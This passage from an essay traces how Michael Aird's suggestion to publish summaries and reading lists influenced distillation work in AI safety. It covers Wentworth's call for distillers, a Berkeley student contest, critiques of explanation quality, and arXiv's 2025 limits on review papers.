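The other 30 links come from posts and are better evidence, although one post is Aird's own directory and another is counted twice because it appeared on both the EA Forum and LessWrong. The post with the most points, Lizka's essay on "EA should", is about wording. Others are much closer to what Aird wanted, including annotated lists of project ideas and career advice from July 2020, a 2022 list of resources on criticism and a 2023 list for people interested in law. The people who made these lists evidently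 thought Aird's suggestion was relevant, but they might have made them without it. The count also excludes anyone who took his advice without linking to him.

The newest post that links to the database is *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), from July 2026. NunoSempere introduces it as "very old work" that had never appeared on the Forum, so its date doesn't show that people were still drawing on the database six years later.

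## Links to distillation work in AI safety

Only three of the posts that link to Aird's suggestion have "AI" in their titles. Another linking post, by Lizka, is about distillation in general. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), wrote the call for distillation that most clearly influenced AI safety. His post does not mention Aird.

### Posts that cite Aird

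Aird's influence is clearest in Lizka's *Distillation and research debt* (15 March 2022), a link post to Olah and Carter's essay. Lizka thinks Aird sent her the essay. She thanks him and three others for conversations and feedback that led to the post, and she lists his suggestion first in her related reading. Her advice includes posting summaries and sharing collections, so she treats both of Aird's formats as part of distillation, a word he had mentioned only in passing. She also suggests considering distillation as a career, which goes further than Aird did.

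Lizka argues that research does good only if the right people understand it. AI comes up only as an example, when she describes new mathematics that alignment researchers might be able to use.

Four months later, Aldred (2022) applied the suggestion to AI in *AI timelines by bio anchors*, which collects the debate over a report by Ajeya Cotra. The report forecasts when transformative AI will arrive by comparing the computation needed to train it with biological quantities, such as the computation a brain performs in a lifetime. Aldred had not seen the summaries, responses and rebuttals in one place, and offered the collection "in the spirit of" Aird's post. Aldred starred the core reading, chosen mainly for being concise.

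Readers then suggested additions to Aldred's list, as Aird had hoped they would for his own lists. Within eight hours, Aird suggested four interviews and talks in which Cotra explains the report more accessibly, and in November he suggested a podcast. Four other people suggested further pieces, including some of their own, and Aldred added the suggestions to the list.

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the report's headline forecast, centred on the 2050s, no longer seems plausible, and current estimates mostly run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The newest dated entry in Aldred's collection is from 2023, so someone who relied on it alone would understand the argument well but have an out-of-date forecast.

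*Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, a LessWrong post from October 2023, is even closer to what Aird had in mind. Its author had been reading about the British government's new AI taskforce while preparing a longer piece for Convergence Analysis, Aird's old employer. Most of what they read probably wouldn't fit in that piece, so they published it as a brief summary. The third post with "AI" in its title, on research into ideal AI governance, has only five points.

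These three posts are about forecasting and governance. None of them explains technical alignment research, which was what Wentworth wanted.

### Wentworth's call for distillers

Wentworth's *Call For Distillers* (2022) appeared on LessWrong that spring, and someone else copied it to the EA Forum on 6 April, three weeks after Lizka's post. Wentworth cites neither Lizka nor Aird, though the timing might suggest a connection. Among the posts that the two sites list, none links to both his call and Aird's suggestion. He could easily have picked up the word "distillation" elsewhere. Raemon had already defined it in *Distillation & Pedagogy*, a topic page last edited in August 2020 that quotes *Research Debt* at length.

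Wentworth complains that many alignment researchers explain their work badly, and that even those who explain it well need a long time to do so. He published one of his own posts about two months after working out the rough mathematics. He still didn't think the explanation was very good, and he hadn't yet written one that showed why the result was interesting.

Wentworth proposes two roles. An independent distiller works alone on other people's published research, explaining its purpose, inventing new examples and finding the intuitive story behind the argument. His example is Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, though for a somewhat broader audience than Wentworth has in mind. An adjunct distiller works directly with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking and why. Mark Xu had done this for the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano.

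Few people can produce good new examples and intuitive stories from a page of mathematics, and Wentworth expects this to limit the supply of independent distillers. For adjuncts, he thinks the main difficulty is finding a researcher to work with. Adjuncts also need to write decent things quickly and often, without too much perfectionism. In either role, the distiller should do most of the work of getting the researcher's ideas across to the reader. In Olah and Carter's terms, an adjunct takes on much of the researcher's effort of explaining, and a good explanation saves every reader effort.

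Distillation is a much bigger job than the one Aird suggested. One person who distilled a piece of Wentworth's work spent about three days on it, but only two or three hours understanding the original, or about a tenth of the time if a working day is eight hours. Aird argued that people can publish with little extra effort because they are learning anyway, but this doesn't help much when nearly all the effort comes after the learning.

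Wentworth's advice for beginners is closer to Aird's. He tells people who want to become independent distillers to choose some research, distil it and show funders the results, but warns that they may need practice before the results are very good. Many of the people who responded were beginners.

### The student contest

In April 2022, EA UC Berkeley's *Calling for Student Submissions* announced an AI Safety Distillation Contest with a top prize of $2,500. The organiser says Wentworth's post inspired the contest. Students had to explain a piece of alignment research more clearly and add a new example or application, which is more than Aird asks of a summary. The announcement lists recruiting computer science students as the contest's first aim, and says only that the contest would "potentially" produce useful distillations.

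The organiser received 48 distinct submissions from students at 26 universities. Five judges, who all worked on alignment, split the entries so that two scored each one. The rubric covered depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility. Judges could also award points for an "X-factor" that these criteria missed, and they gave each entry an overall rating out of ten. The announcement also listed rigour, but the organiser's later description of the rubric leaves it out.

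To allow for strict and lenient judges, the organiser divided each score by that judge's average, so a 50 from someone who averaged 40 became 1.25. Nineteen entries scored above average with both judges. The organiser ranked these by adding their places on the two judges' lists.

Adam Khoja of UC Berkeley won with an explanation of Wentworth's own programme of "selection theorems", which concern the kinds of agent that evolution, training and similar processes tend to produce. Gabriel Wu of Harvard came second with an explanation of universal adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that can make an image classifier mislabel most pictures. Fifteen others won $250 or $500 each. At the advertised rates, the prizes totalled $9,000.

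The organiser estimated spending 60 to 80 hours on the contest, and that everyone else spent about 70 hours in total. That is roughly three hours per submission, excluding the students' own work. The organiser thought this worthwhile if it led a few people to AI safety careers or research opportunities that they would not otherwise have found.

Early signs were encouraging. Most of the five Berkeley submissions came from students new to the group, and a couple of the newcomers had joined its reading groups or come to its social events. After asking Wentworth for feedback, the organiser reported that the winner seemed to be at about the right level for SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. None of this shows what the students would have done without the contest. The organiser planned to ask other universities whether they had seen similar effects.

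There is even less evidence about whether the entries helped readers. The organiser, who had not studied computer science, found them helpful, and so did a couple of other people. The contest is some evidence that prizes can find promising students, but it hardly tests whether the students' explanations saved other people work.

Two other projects from August 2022 also built on interest in distillers. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* invited people to a six-week course, in groups of three or four, to work out what makes a distillation helpful and then write one. In *Another call for EA distillers*, Hazell (2022) extended Wentworth's idea to all of EA and asked for a person or small team to summarize its most important new work.

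### Can encouragement and prizes produce good explanations?

Issa Rice argued on LessWrong on 25 May 2022 that the call and the contest both relied on mistaken assumptions. Rice thinks good explanation depends heavily on taste, is hard to learn alone, and is something almost nobody can do reliably. If so, encouraging people or offering them money will mostly produce more mediocre explanations. Rice still supports both as secondary measures.

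Mentoring would take the skill more seriously, but Rice doubts it could reach many people and worries it would keep the knowledge within a small circle. Rice would rather treat exposition as a science and study what makes explanations work. Bright school pupils write terrible proofs, but a university course or a few textbooks can reliably teach them to write better ones. Rice hopes explanation can one day be taught as reliably. *Exposition as science*, Rice's follow-up from July, offers examples of progress and ideas for more, though Rice calls the list disorganized.

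Wentworth broadly agreed. He thought his call had been worth writing because it took relatively little effort, but that it had not addressed the main bottleneck. He was more hopeful than Rice about money, because funders should find it unusually easy to identify the few great explainers. Their work is public, and even people with less expertise should be able to follow it. He thought the main risk was that readers would feel they had understood something when they hadn't, and that the remedy was for them to try using what they had supposedly learned.

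A reader of Wentworth's original call suggested that writers find such problems by sitting with someone from the intended audience as they read a draft and think aloud, to see where they get stuck. This would take much less work than developing a science of exposition, and a beginner could do it. It would reveal confusing passages, but it could miss errors in a clear explanation. One person raised a similar worry about the contest, that an entry might read well but contain misunderstandings only a specialist would notice.

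A later reviewer of Wentworth's post on LessWrong called what followed a "Distillation Wave". They found some of the distillations great but many "kinda meh", and had begun to flinch at titles containing the word "distillation". They explained that writing a distillation is a natural way to learn, but most people who do it aren't skilled yet, so good distillations became harder to find. The reviewer didn't think this contradicted Wentworth, who had asked for distillers and listed the skills they need. Contests and training programmes had produced distillations, but not necessarily dedicated distillers.

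This is one reader's impression, but other people who had written distillations partly agreed. One said that most distillations they had seen, including many of their own, were useful as exercises but "completely useless for most other people". Another suspected they had learned more from writing theirs than anyone would from reading them.

The objection applies directly to Aird's summaries, because he recommends writing them while learning. A student can get the benefit of writing without publishing, so that benefit is not a reason to publish. A commenter on Hazell's post defended beginners' work, arguing that a decent distillation by a newcomer is still valuable and that a senior researcher can check it in far less time than it would take to write one. That seems right for a few promising pieces, but checking dozens would use up a lot of the time that distillation is supposed to save.

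The objection is also weaker outside technical work. Aird didn't have to find the intuition behind a proof to write his four-minute introduction to information hazards. A newcomer may know better than an expert which parts of such a topic confuse other newcomers, though someone still needs to correct the newcomer's mistakes.

### Does the objection reach collections?

Bare lists mostly avoid the risk of a muddled explanation, since someone can post ten links on the unilateralist's curse without being good at explaining it. Aldred's collection also shows that other people can fix a list in a comment, one source at a time, whereas a muddled explanation may need rewriting.

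Lists can still add noise, though, if there are many of them and each is only roughly relevant. Choosing well also takes expertise. Raemon's topic page now includes a 2024 list by the researcher Neel Nanda of favourite papers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Nanda calls the list "extremely opinionated" in its title, and those opinions are a good reason to read it, since Nanda knows the field well and can give advice that a beginner collecting the same papers could not.

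Neither Nanda's list nor Charbel-Raphaël's *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, another 2024 guide on the page, links to Aird's suggestion. No AI safety overview from 2025 links to it either. People in AI safety evidently still make the kinds of post that Aird recommended, but researchers had plenty of reasons to make reading lists before he suggested it.

### Language models and the cost of a summary

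In 2022, readers of the EA Forum copy of *Call For Distillers* asked when large language models could start distilling posts. One thought an attempt with GPT-3 would be mostly entertaining, and proposed a monthly award for spotting the machine-written post.

By late 2025 the volume of such writing had become a practical problem for arXiv, the site where many AI researchers share papers before peer review. On 31 October arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that it would now take computer science review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them. Review articles survey existing research, so they resemble Aird's summaries and collections. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv's explanation that language models have made papers without new results "fast and easy to write".

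404 Media quotes a more specific complaint, that the low-effort papers are "little more than annotated bibliographies" and don't seriously discuss open research questions. That nearly describes Aird's collections, but he never presented them as research articles, and a list can help a newcomer without discussing open questions. The Decoder adds that volunteer moderators had been struggling with the surge, so the burden has moved from the people who write reviews to the people who check them.

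The complaint is about quantity and thin content, so it is better evidence that reviews have become easy to produce than that they have become inaccurate. In 2020 a long annotated list was decent evidence that somebody had looked at the sources, but a model can now produce similar notes for someone who has read none of them. This makes a statement of what the compiler has and hasn't read, like the one Aird gave in his list on civilizational collapse, more useful than it was then.

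Readers can also ask a model for a list. If it gives them an equally good one in two minutes, a published list saves each of them at most two minutes. On the earlier invented figures, a one-hour list would then need 30 readers to break even, up from six. The author can use a model too, so the list may take less than an hour to make. Aird's advantage over keyword search has also narrowed, because a model can recognize what a text is about even if the expected word never appears.

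Models help less with ideas that people discuss mostly in person, a problem Aird complained about. The person who spent three days on Wentworth's work thought many of the most valuable distillations would probably come from talking to researchers about things they are too busy to write up. A model could turn a recording of such a conversation into a readable draft, but somebody would still have to arrange the conversation and get the researcher to check the result. Those two tasks are much of what Wentworth wanted an adjunct distiller to do.
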